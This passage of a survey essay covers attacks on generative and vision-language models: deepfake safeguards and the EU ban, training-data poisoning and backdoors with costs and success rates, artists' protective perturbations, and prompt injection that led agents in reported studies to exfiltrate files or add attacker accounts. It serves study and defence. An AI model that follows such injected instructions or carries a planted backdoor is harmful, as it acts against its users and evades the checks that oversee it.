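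| Pornography | 30.4 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 49.8 |
| Gore | 91.1 | 4.0 | 24.3 | 61.8 |
| Violence | 65.6 | 55.2 | 56.2 | 95.2 |
| Public figures | 96.4 | 100.0 | 82.5 | 87.2 |
| Harm only in the sequence | 90.6 | 4.3 | 3.5 | 3.2 |

The two generators with output filters produced far less pornography and gore than the other two. None of the four had a check designed for public figures, so the rates for that category were high and users hardly needed a jailbreak.

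The last row covers videos whose frames look harmless individually but are unsafe together. Open-Sora had the lowest rate despite having no filter, because it couldn't produce such sequences, whereas Pika could. A low rate may therefore reflect a weak generator, and the risk should grow as generators improve. An output filter that checks frames separately would miss this kind of harm. *Jailbreaking on Text-to-Video Models via Scene Splitting Strategy* (2025) exploits the same weakness with a series of scenes. *Two Frames Matter* (2026) describes SafeWatch, a guard model that classifies videos under policies the operator can adjust.

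Newer video generators also accept a starting picture. *SafeGen-Bench* (2026) tests five of them against compositional attacks, using 392 pairs of starting pictures and text. Starting pictures limit how well concept erasure can protect real people. Erasing a celebrity's name doesn't help if the user uploads a photograph of her face, and a private person has no name in the model to erase.

### Sexual images of real people

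A chat model that generates images allows one more safeguard, since the language model can refuse a request before any picture exists. But it also makes misuse easier, because a user can upload a photograph and ask in plain words for a change. In early 2026, Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, caused international outrage by producing sexualised pictures of real people. One was a fake picture of Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, in a bikini, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, which relays a Politico report. Attack of the Fanboy's *The EU is banning nudify apps starting in December* (2026) reports that X later announced new limits on the image tool and that several countries restricted access to X. Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) says that Grok contributed to millions of non-consensual explicit images, including images of minors,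 but names no source for the figure.

Press accounts don't describe Grok's internal checks, but they report that the chatbot allowed these pictures, and X responded by adding limits. This suggests a missing or very permissive safeguard more than a clever bypass. "Nudification" apps are designed to undress people in photographs, so they have no safeguard to defeat. Research on jailbreaks is of little use against them, and the remedies have to come from law, app stores and payment services.

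### The EU ban

A ban on such systems under the EU's AI Act took effect on 2 December 2026. Nobody may sell them, put them into service or use them in the EU, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Fines reach €35 million or, for a company, up to 7% of worldwide annual turnover. The ban covers realistic images, video and sound that depict an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexually explicit acts without that person's consent, as well as child sexual abuse material. Consent must be voluntary, specific, informed and unambiguous, according to UA.News' *EU bans non-consensual intimate deepfakes*.

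The ban also covers general-purpose generators whose providers haven't taken adequate precautions. Providers have to filter content, detect prohibited material, block requests for it and review reports of violations. A provider that lacks a safeguard can therefore break the law even if it never intended the misuse. It is less clear how well a safeguard must resist deliberate attack to count as adequate. The European Commission has published draft guidelines on how the ban applies and is taking comments until 8 January 2027.

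Since a filter can't detect consent, a cautious provider may have to refuse all sexual edits of photographs of real people. It is also unclear what counts as intimate. A bikini picture like the one of Busch doesn't obviously show intimate parts, though such pictures helped bring about the ban. Critics quoted by Attack of the Fanboy also object that victims must prove they are identifiable, and would rather make the person who creates or shares an image prove consent.

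Enforcement falls to national authorities and the EU's AI Office. On the first day, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing about nudification apps. Nine of the ten most popular undressing sites in the EU were still accessible that day, according to a German think tank cited by UA.News. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed the regulators who are supposed to act against these sites.

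## Poisoned training data, backdoors and protective perturbations

A generator's developer controls its filters and weights. Artists and people with photographs online control neither, but they can alter the pictures that developers and users collect, and so can attackers.

An attacker may poison training data to make a model worse or to plant a backdoor that a trigger activates. A protective perturbation is a small change that people make to their own image or voice recording to make it less useful to a generative model. These categories overlap. Nightshade, a free tool for artists, is a poisoning attack that its makers offer as a defence.

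Shan, Ding and colleagues described Nightshade in *Prompt-Specific Poisoning Attacks on Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023). Suppose an artist runs Nightshade on a drawing of a dog before posting it. The software changes the pixels slightly, so that a person still sees a dog but an image encoder produces nearly the same vectors as for a cat. A generator that trains on enough of these drawings, with captions that mention dogs, starts to draw cats when users ask for dogs. Fewer than 100 altered images could corrupt a prompt in Stable Diffusion XL, because even in a training set of billions of pictures, only a small share relates to any one word. The damage also spread to related words.

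Nightshade's stated goal is to raise the cost of training on unlicensed images until developers prefer to pay for licences. But a poisoned model gives worse results to all its users, including those who never copied an artist's work. Whether poisoning is an attack or a defence depends on who altered the images and why, which the images don't show. An artist whose request to be left out of training data was ignored has altered only her own work. Someone who uses the same software to flood the web with altered pictures of a competitor's product is committing sabotage.

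### Three pairs out of three million

Models that learn from images and captions are easy to poison because nobody reads most of their training data. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, point out that labelling ImageNet, an older image dataset, cost an estimated several million dollars. Web captions, like those CLIP learned from, avoid that expense, but anyone can post them.

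Carlini and Terzis first tried to make a CLIP model misclassify one particular photograph. They added these pairs to its training data:

P = {(x′, c) : c in C}

Here x′ is the photograph and C is a set of captions that suit the wrong label, such as sentences about basketball. The captions have to vary because CLIP's training can bring the vectors of a photograph and its caption closer together by moving either one. With a single caption, training might move the caption's vector and leave the photograph's vector where it was. With many different captions, moving the photograph's vector is simpler.

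With three poisoned pairs in a dataset of three million, the model chose the attacker's label for the photograph from 1,000 possible labels 40% of the time. On another dataset, the attack succeeded 20% of the time with 15 poisoned pairs among 15 million.

To create a backdoor, the researchers put the same checkered patch, covering less than 1% of each picture, on many different photographs and gave them all captions for the target label. Poisoning 300 of the three million pairs (0.01%) made the backdoor work about half the time. Two unrelated photographs normally had a similarity of about 0.1 in the model's vector space, but adding the patch to both raised it to 0.78. The model had learned to treat the patch as the most important thing in the picture. Its accuracy on ordinary pictures did not fall significantly, so a standard test wouldn't have revealed the backdoor.

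A larger dataset doesn't necessarily weaken a backdoor. When Carlini and Terzis kept the number of poisoned pairs at 300 and varied the dataset from 50,000 pairs to three million, the strength of the backdoor hardly changed. With only 75 poisoned pairs, the backdoor weakened once the dataset exceeded a million. The number of poisoned examples therefore seems to matter more than their share, at least up to three million pairs, which is less than a hundredth of the number OpenAI used to train CLIP.

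### Buying part of a dataset

These experiments assume that the attacker can get pictures into the dataset. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how an attacker could do this after the dataset is published. Collections such as LAION-400M contain web addresses and captions rather than the pictures themselves, so each developer has to download the pictures, sometimes years later. By then some of the domain names have expired, and anyone who buys one can choose which pictures the next developer receives from it.

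In 2023, controlling about 40,000 images in LAION-400M, or 0.01% of the dataset, cost no more than $60 a year. New datasets were vulnerable too. On the day COYO-700M was released, a buyer with $1,000 could already have taken over 0.1% of its images, because its makers had spent nearly a year collecting them.

To find out whether developers still downloaded these lists, the researchers bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets and recorded the requests. They served error messages instead of pictures, so they poisoned nothing, but over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

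Someone who buys domains can't change the captions, which are fixed in the published list, so the researchers chose addresses whose captions already mentioned the label they wanted. They replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a CLIP-style model on the result. The model misclassified the target photograph as intended 60% of the time. In a second test, they made Stable Diffusion's safety filter, which relies on CLIP, flag a chosen picture as unsafe more than 90% of the time. The domains with suitable captions had a total price of up to $1,000, which is still cheap, though the $60 figure doesn't apply to these tests.

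Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had done this. In one older dataset, a single domain had changed both its owner and its pictures, and the new owner was only showing advertisements.

A dataset's publisher can guard against this by including a cryptographic hash of every picture, a short code that changes if the file changes. The downloading software then discards any picture that doesn't match. Six of the ten datasets added such checks after the researchers contacted their publishers, but three datasets released later lacked them. One reason may be that a strict check also discards harmless images. It would reject about 183 million images in LAION-400M that had changed between the dataset's release and August 2022, nearly all of them presumably for innocent reasons such as resizing. Hashes also can't detect poison that was already online when the publisher compiled the list,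 so a Nightshade drawing, which doesn't change after it is posted, would pass.

### Poison in the fine-tuning data of VLMs

The data that turn a language model into a VLM are fewer and better checked, and a person might notice a photograph of a dog with a caption about basketball. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Shadowcast*, therefore made poisoned pairs in which the text correctly describes what a person sees. To make a model mistake Donald Trump for Joe Biden, they started with pictures of Biden and truthful captions that named him. They then altered each picture so that the encoder gave it nearly the vectors of a picture of Trump:

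minimise ‖F(x_p) − F(x_Trump)‖₂, with ‖x_p − x_Biden‖∞ ≤ ε

where F is the encoder and x_p the poisoned picture. A reviewer sees Biden with Biden's name. The language model receives something close to Trump's vectors with Biden's name, and learns to connect the two. Nightshade works on the same principle.

The researchers fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on 3,500 ordinary pairs plus the poison. With 50 poisoned pairs (1.4%), the model identified Trump as Biden in more than 95% of new pictures. A second attack, which made it read a car's engine warning light as a low-fuel light, succeeded more than 80% of the time. Other versions taught the model to describe junk food as nutritious and video games as good for physical health, in fluent text that didn't seem out of place. The video game result is less impressive than it sounds, because unpoisoned LLaVA already praised the games' health benefits for about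 half of the pictures. Most attacks still worked, though less well, when Xu and colleagues computed the poison on a different VLM. Most also worked on compressed images.

In *ImgTrojan*, Tao, Zhong and colleagues (2024) planted a backdoor that lets a malicious user jailbreak the model with an ordinary-looking photograph, whereas Shadowcast misleads honest users. They replaced the captions of a few training images with the text of a known jailbreak, so LLaVA-1.5 learned to recite the jailbreak when asked to describe those images. The user later shows the model one of the images, asks for a description, and then makes the harmful request. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that the model answered for each of two jailbreak texts.

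| Poisoned images among 9,198 | First text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 62.5 | 8.3 |
| 9 | 61.4 | 0.0 |
| 92 | 83.5 | 28.1 |

After the same training without poison, the model answered 8.8%. One poisoned image was therefore enough with the first text, but the second text had no useful effect until the researchers poisoned 1% of the data. The attack also depends on the model reciting the text. When the user did not ask for a description, the rate with 92 poisoned images fell from 83.5% to 20.3%. A filter on the model's answers could look for the recited text.

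Tao and colleagues argue that common safeguards miss the poison, but their figures are less discouraging. In their test, 78% of poisoned pairs passed a standard check of whether picture and caption match. Those pairs, however, had the true caption added after the jailbreak text, and poison of that form succeeded only 17.1% of the time with the first text and 3.7% with the second. Fine-tuning the poisoned model again on 10,000 clean examples cut the first text's success rate from 83.5% to 20.3% but raised the second's from 28.1% to 39.6%, perhaps because the extra training made the model more willing to follow instructions in general.

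### Triggers in words and pictures

*BackdoorVLM* (2025) compares 12 backdoor attacks on LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, with about 1% of the fine-tuning data poisoned. The table shows how often three kinds of trigger produced three of the effects the benchmark covers: a fixed refusal, an answer to a harmful request, and one concept replaced with another.

| Model and trigger | Refusal (%) | Jailbreak (%) | Wrong concept (%) |
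|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, words in the question | 100.0 | 99.7 | 73.0 |
| LLaVA, patch on the picture | 0.0 | 32.3 | 17.1 |
| LLaVA, pattern blended into the picture | 97.3 | 95.4 | 70.2 |
| Qwen, words in the question | 99.9 | 100.0 | 77.5 |
| Qwen, patch on the picture | 5.2 | 37.2 | 19.9 |
| Qwen, pattern blended into the picture | 64.3 | 69.0 | 36.3 |

Text triggers were much more reliable than most image triggers, and when an attack used both, the model mainly learned the text trigger. The patch had almost no effect on LLaVA, where jailbreaks succeeded 32.3% of the time with it and 26.1% without it. By contrast, the patch worked on CLIP, where the poison acted on the image encoder itself.

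In the benchmark's jailbreak tests, an unpoisoned LLaVA answered 35.6% of the harmful requests. After training with a text backdoor, it answered none of them unless the trigger was present. An ordinary safety test would therefore have rated the backdoored model as safer, which is a risk for anyone testing a model downloaded from elsewhere.

Shadowcast scored 0.0% in the same benchmark. This doesn't directly contradict Xu and colleagues' result, because the benchmark used about 20,000 clean examples and retrained all of the model's weights, while they used 3,500 and trained only a small set of added weights. But the different results suggest that the success of this subtler kind of poison depends heavily on how the victim model is trained.

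Some newer backdoors have no patch or code word to look for. *Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation* (2025) uses a mismatch between the picture and the question as the trigger, which the model learns from one poisoned example for every 20 clean ones. Jain and colleagues describe a backdoor that activates when the model discusses a certain object, and another that is planted in an image encoder and passes to every VLM built on that encoder. Other researchers have put backdoors into models that control vehicles and robots.

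Defenders can look for poison in the data, train in a way that resists it, or examine the finished model. *Assimilation Matters* (2025) examines the finished model, which suits a company that downloads a model without its training data. *A Patch-based Cross-view Regularized Framework for Backdoor Defense* (2026) changes the training. A backdoored model tends to give one fixed answer to any picture containing the trigger, so the method alters blocks of each picture and constrains how the model's outputs differ between versions. It also keeps the model from becoming too certain of any one answer. The paper describes 5% as a typical poisoning rate, low enough to make the signs of a backdoor hard to find, but ImgTrojan's single poisoned image was only about 0.01% of the training data.

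### Protective perturbations and what they attack

Nightshade targets a model's training as a whole. Other tools are designed to protect a particular person's picture, style, face or voice, and each attacks a different step of the imitation process.

PhotoGuard is meant to stop people from editing a photograph with a diffusion model, for example to put the person in it into a compromising scene. Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues presented it in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing* (2023). Its simpler version attacks the generator's image encoder E, which turns the photograph into vectors before the editing starts. The software looks for the change δ that will

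minimise ‖E(x + δ) − E(x_grey)‖², with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where x is the photograph and x_grey is a plain grey picture. The search uses projected gradient descent, as the image jailbreaks do. If it succeeds, the photograph looks normal to a person but reaches the generator as something close to a grey rectangle, so the edited picture bears little relation to the original. A stronger version attacks the whole editing process, including the steps that remove noise, and needs far more computation.

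Glaze (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) is software that helps protect an artist's style from mimicry. A mimic can fine-tune a generator on a few dozen of an artist's works and then use it to produce new pictures in that style. To interfere with this learning, Glaze first makes a version of each work in a very different style, such as Van Gogh's. It then changes the original slightly so that an encoder's vectors for it resemble those for the restyled version. A generator trained on the protected works should learn the wrong style. In surveys of more than 1,000 artists, Glaze disrupted mimicry more than 92% of the time, and more than 85% of the time when the mimic used countermeasures known to Glaze's makers.

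Anti-DreamBooth (Van Le, Phung and colleagues, 2023) alters photographs of faces to protect them against DreamBooth, a method for fine-tuning a generator on a handful of photographs of one person so that it can place that person in any scene. This protection is harder to compute than PhotoGuard's because the model it targets changes as it trains on the protected photographs. The software therefore alternates between training a copy of the generator on the current photographs and altering the photographs to increase that copy's errors.

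Yu, Zhai and Zhang (2023) created AntiFake to protect voice recordings from cloning. Voice-cloning software condenses a short recording into vectors that describe the speaker, then produces new speech from them. AntiFake changes the recording so that those vectors describe somebody else, while human listeners still recognise the speaker. Its makers reported that it protected more than 95% of recordings from the cloning systems they tested.

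### The protector moves first

The argument for these tools is that imitation starts from a picture or recording, which its owner can change before publishing. This protects people if the change survives whatever a mimic does to the file and works on the model the mimic uses, and if the mimic has no unprotected copies.

Many people already cannot meet the last condition. An established artist has years of unaltered work online, and a private person appears in photographs that friends have posted. A new artist releasing new work is more likely to meet it.

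The other two conditions are hard to meet because the protector has to act first. A jailbreaker can study a model's defences and design an attack around them. Here the protector computes the adversarial pattern, and has to publish it without knowing which model or cleaning method it will face. The mimic can save the protected picture, wait for better software and try several ways to purify it, and the protector can't recall the saved copies.

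Hönig, Rando and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024). They took artworks protected by Glaze, Anti-DreamBooth and a third tool, Mist, cleaned them with simple, widely available methods, and fine-tuned a generator on them. People then compared its imitations with ones made from unprotected works. None of the tools gave reliable protection, and adding a little noise before enlarging the picture with ordinary upscaling software was especially effective at defeating them. Switching to a fine-tuning program that Glaze's makers had not tested was enough to weaken Glaze. The researchers concluded that the tools could give artists a false sense of security.

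Glaze's makers responded with an updated version designed to resist the upscaling method. They had said from the start that Glaze isn't a permanent solution and that future methods might overcome it. An update helps protect works an artist hasn't yet published, but not copies a mimic has already collected.

LightShed (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) relies on the tools being public. Anyone can run Nightshade on their own pictures to produce as many pairs of protected and unprotected images as they like. The researchers trained a network on such pairs to recognise the added pattern, reconstruct it and subtract it. The network detected images protected by Nightshade almost without error and also weakened the protection from other tools.

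If a developer detects pictures protected by Nightshade and discards them, Nightshade has still done what the artist wanted, because her work stays out of the model. A developer defeats it only by removing the perturbation and then training on the pictures. Glaze is different, because an individual mimic who has chosen one artist to copy has no reason to discard her pictures.

Voice protection has the same weakness, though the evidence is more mixed. In *De-AntiFake* (2025), Fan, Chen and colleagues found that existing purification methods removed much of the protection but left distortions that still made the cloned voices worse. They got better clones by adding a second step, which uses the sounds of the spoken words to bring the cleaned recording closer to natural speech. Zhang, one of AntiFake's makers, had expected that the details of such tools would have to change as cloning software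 improved, but that the basic strategy would keep working. That may be true for new recordings, but a voice doesn't change much in a few years, so one old recording whose protection has failed may be enough to clone it.

The tools still have some use despite these results. A casual mimic may not bother to clean the pictures, and a company that collects millions of works may prefer to avoid those that could damage its model. But someone determined to imitate a particular artist has the strongest reason to clean the pictures, and doing so doesn't require much skill. An artist who posts work only because she believes Glaze protects it could end up worse off than if she had kept it offline.

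Salman and colleagues recognised that it is hard to protect a photograph against future models, and proposed that developers of generators make sure new models still respond to old protections. A mimic would then gain no advantage by waiting for a newer model from those developers. But a developer willing to cooperate could instead refuse to edit any picture with a machine-readable mark, which would be easier to build than a perturbation that has to fool every future encoder. Neither arrangement would stop someone who runs an open model at home and can strip out the mark or perturbation first.

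## Attacks on agents that read screens and on robots

An attacker may post an altered picture in the hope that an AI agent will come across it. An agent is a model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as clicking, typing or moving a robot's arm, and gets a new view of its surroundings after each action.

Most attacks on agents are prompt injection, so the victim is the honest user who set the task. The attacker usually controls only a small part of what the model sees. A seller on a shopping site, for example, can choose her own product photo but can't change the rest of the page or the user's request. But she doesn't need a long and useful answer from the model, because one click can send a file or place an order, possibly while nobody is watching. A task may also involve many screens. If 50 screens each held an injection with an independent 1% chance of working, at least one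 would work about 40% of the time.

### From screenshot to click

A computer-use agent operates a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *MIP against Agent*, describe the parts of a typical one. Suppose a user asks it to summarise the latest posts on a social network. Each step then goes as follows:

1. Software takes a screenshot, which may show the browser's buttons, the user's own files and posts by strangers.
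2. A screen parser finds the buttons, text and pictures, draws a numbered box around each, and writes a list describing them.
3. Software resizes the marked screenshot for the VLM, which also receives the user's request, the developer's standing instructions, notes on earlier steps and the parser's list.
4. The VLM writes out its reasoning, a plan and a command, such as a click on box 12.
5. Software turns the command into a real click, and the next step starts with a new screenshot.

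Untrusted pixels enter in the first step, through strangers' posts and any advertisements. If the parser extracts the words in a picture, they reach the VLM a second time as text. They can also return in later steps if the VLM includes them in its notes. The user's request is a small part of the VLM's input. In Aichberger and colleagues' tests, the VLM received about 4,000 tokens of text with a screenshot of a desktop and 5,200 with one of a social network, where the parser had found 62 elements.

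Some agents work from the screenshot alone, while others also read the page's underlying code, so an attack that fails on one kind may work on the other.

### Altered product photos

*Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (Wu, Shah and colleagues, 2024) tested attacks from the position of a seller. It used 200 attacks in VisualWebArena, a test environment with working copies of a shopping site, a classified-ads site and a forum. The attacker could add text to one listing or change one picture, shifting each pixel by at most 16 of 256 brightness levels. The picture took up less than 5% of the screenshot. Typical goals were to make the agent put the attacker's product in the basket, leave a comment, or treat a false statement about an item's colour or price as true.

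The table gives the percentage of tasks in which an agent built on GPT-4o did what the attacker wanted.

| What the attacker changed | How the agent handled pictures | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the listing | Screenshot and page text | 40 |
| Picture, computed on the agent's captioner | Separate open model wrote captions | 31 |
| Picture, computed on CLIP | GPT-4o wrote its own captions | 19 |
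| Picture, computed on CLIP | Screenshot and page text, no captions | 10 |

The attack in the second row was possible because developers had, for convenience, given the agent a small open model to describe pictures, and the attacker could compute changes to a picture directly on that model. The captioner repeated the attacker's text 92% of the time, though GPT-4o acted on it much less often. When the older GPT-4V replaced GPT-4o, the same attack succeeded 67% of the time. Wu and colleagues guess that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o to give less weight to instructions from untrusted material.

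Without the captioner, the altered picture had to work on a closed model while filling only a small part of a large screenshot. In a separate simulation, the CLIP attack's success rose from 13% to 38% when the picture was both larger and filled more of the screen. Removing the text that described the original picture raised the two rates to 29% and 55%. The researchers suspect that phone apps, where one picture can fill much of the screen, are more vulnerable.

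All of these rates assume that the agent sees the picture, because each test started on the page that contained it.

### Pop-ups that only a machine would click

Attackers who don't need to hide can use plainly visible text, as in the typographic attacks on chatbots. Zhang, Yu and Yang (2024), in *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, put pop-ups on the screen that most people would recognise and ignore. Averaged over five models and three set-ups, the agents clicked on the pop-up in 86% of the steps where one appeared. The share of tasks they completed fell from about 35% to 18%. Clicking a pop-up did nothing, so the agents failed these tasks even though no malicious page opened.

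The default pop-up had an unrealistic advantage because its headline summarised the user's request. The researchers also tried a fake virus alert and a headline that a language model guessed from the rest of the screen. The table gives the percentage of steps in which the agent clicked the pop-up.

| Headline | OSWorld, screenshot only | OSWorld, labelled elements | VisualWebArena, labelled elements |
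|---|---|---|---|
| The user's request | 93.3 | 91.8 | 62.1 |
| Fake virus alert | 90.0 | 58.3 | 1.1 |
| Guess at the request | 53.9 | 34.4 | 8.0 |

The first two columns come from GPT-4-Turbo on desktop tasks, and the third from GPT-4o on websites. On websites, an attacker who didn't know the request had little success. Zhang and colleagues' claim that the attacker hardly needs to know where the pop-up will appear is true of agents that receive a numbered label for each element. For the agent with only a screenshot, clicks fell from 93.3% to 11.3% when the pop-up no longer stated its own coordinates. An advertiser often can't supply those coordinates, because it doesn't know where the advertisement will appear on a user's screen.

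These models are now old, and clicking is only the first part of an attack. In *VPI-Bench*, Cao, Lim and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents would go on to complete the malicious task. They built imitations of five services, with 306 variants in total, each containing visible instructions for a task such as finding a private file and sending it. The instructions appeared in pop-ups on the copies of Amazon, Booking.com and BBC News, and in messages on the other two. The table gives the percentage of malicious tasks that each agent completed, for five of the eight agents tested.

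| Agent | Amazon | Booking | BBC | Messenger | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whole computer | 4.4 | 12.2 | 0.0 | 51.3 | 44.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whole computer | 31.7 | 36.7 | 16.7 | 46.2 | 37.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, browser only | 100.0 | 98.3 | 96.5 | 16.7 | 36.7 |
| GPT-5, browser only | 96.5 | 84.2 | 96.5 | 76.7 | 50.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3, browser only | 79.0 | 75.4 | 82.5 | 70.0 | 41.7 |

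The very high rates for browser agents are weak evidence that the attacks worked through vision, because the instructions were also in the pages' HTML code, which these agents read as text. DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, completed most of the malicious tasks on four of the five sites.

Cao and colleagues attribute the lower rates for agents with access to the whole computer to Anthropic's training and its extra layer of protection. But those agents also used different software, were tested on different cases and worked from screenshots, so the protections may explain only part of the difference. On Messenger, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse as a whole-computer agent with the protections than as a browser agent without them.

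An injection works better when it resembles the user's task. An agent built on Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the malicious task 96.67% of the time when the user asked it to reply to emails, but only 16.67% of the time when the user just wanted a summary. Adding a warning to the agents' instructions lowered the rate for some combinations of model and site and raised it for others.

### Malicious image patches

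Visible instructions leave evidence that a filter or a person can find. Aichberger and colleagues hid theirs in a patch of slightly altered pixels covering about a seventh of the screen, either in the desktop wallpaper or in a picture on a social network. They looked for the change δ that would

minimise −log p(y | t, q(s + δ)), with δ = 0 outside the patch and ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here s is the screenshot with the parser's boxes, q is the resizing, t is all the text the VLM receives, and y is the exact series of commands the attacker wants. Because the patch encodes the whole series, the agent doesn't have to work out how to carry out the attack. The researchers used two target series, one that fills up the computer's memory and one that opens a chosen website.

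A patch computed for a single request and screenshot always worked on that pair and often worked with other requests, but never on another screenshot. The researchers then computed patches on combinations of 12 requests and 12 screenshots. The next table shows how often the agent produced the exact commands on new requests and new screens. At the higher temperature, the VLM picks its words more randomly. Each range covers the different targets and settings.

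| Test | Temperature 0 (%) | Temperature 1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Same parser | 100 | 75–90 |
| Different parser | 40–98 | 24–71 |
| Patch met after the agent had found its own way to the site | 42–67 | 38–45 |

The attack does not transfer easily to other VLMs. One patch worked at least 92% of the time on all three versions of Llama 3.2 Vision used to compute it, but failed on a fourth. Schaeffer and colleagues likewise failed to transfer image jailbreaks. An attacker therefore has to know or guess which open model the victim's agent uses, and has no direct way to compute such a patch for a closed model.

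Aichberger and colleagues argue that the attack would matter even if it rarely worked, because with hundreds of millions of users, a success rate of one in a million would compromise hundreds of systems. They also suggest that a hijacked agent could spread the attack to other agents by sharing the picture, though neither of the two target behaviours they tested involved sharing it.

### Spread between agents

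Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Smith*, simulated an adversarial picture spreading among agents built on LLaVA-1.5. Each agent keeps an album of recent pictures. In every round, software pairs the agents at random, and one agent in each pair picks a picture from its album and sends it to the other with a question. The other answers and saves the picture. The researchers computed a picture that agents would pick for almost any topic they planned to discuss, and that made both agents in the pair write a harmful sentence the researchers had chosen.

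If c is the share of agents that have the picture, its spread follows

dc/dt = β · c(1 − c)/2 − γ · c

where β is the chance that an agent with the picture passes it to a partner without it, and γ is the chance per round that an agent loses it, for instance because newer pictures have filled the album. The 2 is there because only half of the agents receive a picture in each round. If β is greater than 2γ, the share settles at 1 − 2γ/β. With β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, that is 75%. If β is 2γ or less, the picture eventually dies out.

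When the picture started with one agent out of 256, it had made 88% to 94% of them write the sentence by the sixteenth round. In the run with a million agents, the researchers saved computation by putting the picture in 1,024 albums at the start, and almost every agent was infected within 32 rounds. By their formula, starting from a single agent would take about 14 more rounds under ideal conditions (2 · ln 1,024 ≈ 14).

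This simulation favours the attacker, because its agents constantly send pictures to random strangers and the attacker has the weights of every model involved. Pictures with the instructions written out in words infected no agents. The condition β ≤ 2γ is more generally useful, because an operator can move towards it without knowing what an infected picture looks like. Smaller albums raise γ. Cutting the album from ten pictures to two lowered the share of agents writing the sentence in the sixteenth round from 78–90% to 44–56%. Gu and colleagues didn't find a practical defence that reliably meets the condition, but an operator could stop agents from forwarding pictures if the agents' work doesn't require it.

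### InkJect and the rates for current models

In July 2026 the Israeli security company DeepKeep (2026) announced an attack it calls InkJect. The attacker hides instructions in an image in a public code repository, for example as white text on a white background or as text skewed so that text-recognition software can't read it. An AI coding assistant later opens the image while working for somebody else. In one test, a developer asked for a simple information page, and the assistant also added a login system with an administrator account for the attacker.

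The mechanism is plausible, since VLMs can read text that conventional software misses, and DeepKeep says it reported the problem to OpenAI and Anthropic. But DeepKeep sells protection against such attacks, and it announced this one in a press release. It lists GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 as susceptible and says that success rates varied, but it gives neither the rates nor the number of trials, so the attack could have worked on a given model once in 500 attempts or every time. DeepKeep also says that hardly more than one academic paper has studied this kind of attack, which overlooks most of the work described above.

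Other published rates do include the number of attempts. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives figures from a comparison of recent models on an indirect prompt injection benchmark. The table shows an attacker's chance of success.

| Model | One attempt (%) | Within 15 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | – | 2.6 |
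| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | – | 5.9 |
| Muse Spark | – | 16.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 20.8 |

If each attempt had a 0.2% chance of success, at least one of fifteen independent attempts would succeed about 3% of the time. The 2.0% for Opus 5 is lower, which suggests that its failures were concentrated in the easier cases. None of the attacks behind these figures is identified as an image, so the figures are not evidence of how well the models resist a patch or a pop-up.

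A public contest run by the security company Gray Swan included computer-use agents, coding agents, and agents that use tools such as email. In three weeks, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 models. An attack succeeded only if it caused a harmful action and hid it from the user, and 8,648 attempts, about 3%, did both. Success rates ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successful attacks continued at a roughly constant rate until the contest ended. The overall rates combine all three kinds of agent, so they don't separately measure attacks through screenshots.

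### Robots

Some robots use a language model as a planner, which turns instructions into commands for separate control software. A user can try to jailbreak the planner so that the robot performs a forbidden physical action. *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (2024) describes RoboPAIR, which automates this attack and is adapted from PAIR, an attack on chatbots. In PAIR, one language model writes a prompt, the target answers, and a third model scores the answer from 1 (harmless) to 10 (a full jailbreak). The first model then uses the answer and score to improve the prompt, and the process repeats for a fixed number of rounds.

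According to the survey *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), RoboPAIR and similar methods have high success rates but take a lot of computation and need considerable access to the target. They would therefore be much harder to use for a passer-by who can speak to a delivery robot once than for its owner. The survey also describes planners that refuse a request in words but still produce the commands to carry it out. A test that looks for refusal phrases would count that response as safe even though the robot would act on the commands.

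A third party can instead mislead the planner through its camera. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) did this with signs. Their software searches for wordings that influence the model and collects them in a dictionary, which another model uses to design the signs. They tested the signs on agents for emergency drone landings, driving and tracking objects from the air, and on a real robotic vehicle. The method consistently did better than the best earlier attacks. Signs suit this attack because large letters stay readable as the vehicle approaches, so the attacker doesn't need precise control over pixels. People nearby can also see the sign, though they may take it for an ordinary one.

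A vision-language-action model (VLA) has no separate planner that writes commands in words. It turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. An attacker with its weights can, in principle, use the same gradient search as for a chat model, with a movement as the target:

minimise the average over v of −log p(a | v(x + δ), i)

Here, a is the movement the attacker wants, i is the instruction, x is a surface in the scene, such as a poster, and δ is the change to that surface. The average covers many views v, with different distances, angles and lighting, because the camera image changes whenever the robot moves. A change that works only on one stored image could fail after the first movement. The attack may be easier if any wrong movement will do, since a slight error can make the robot drop a glass. A text filter won't stop the attack, because neither the input nor the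 output contains forbidden words.

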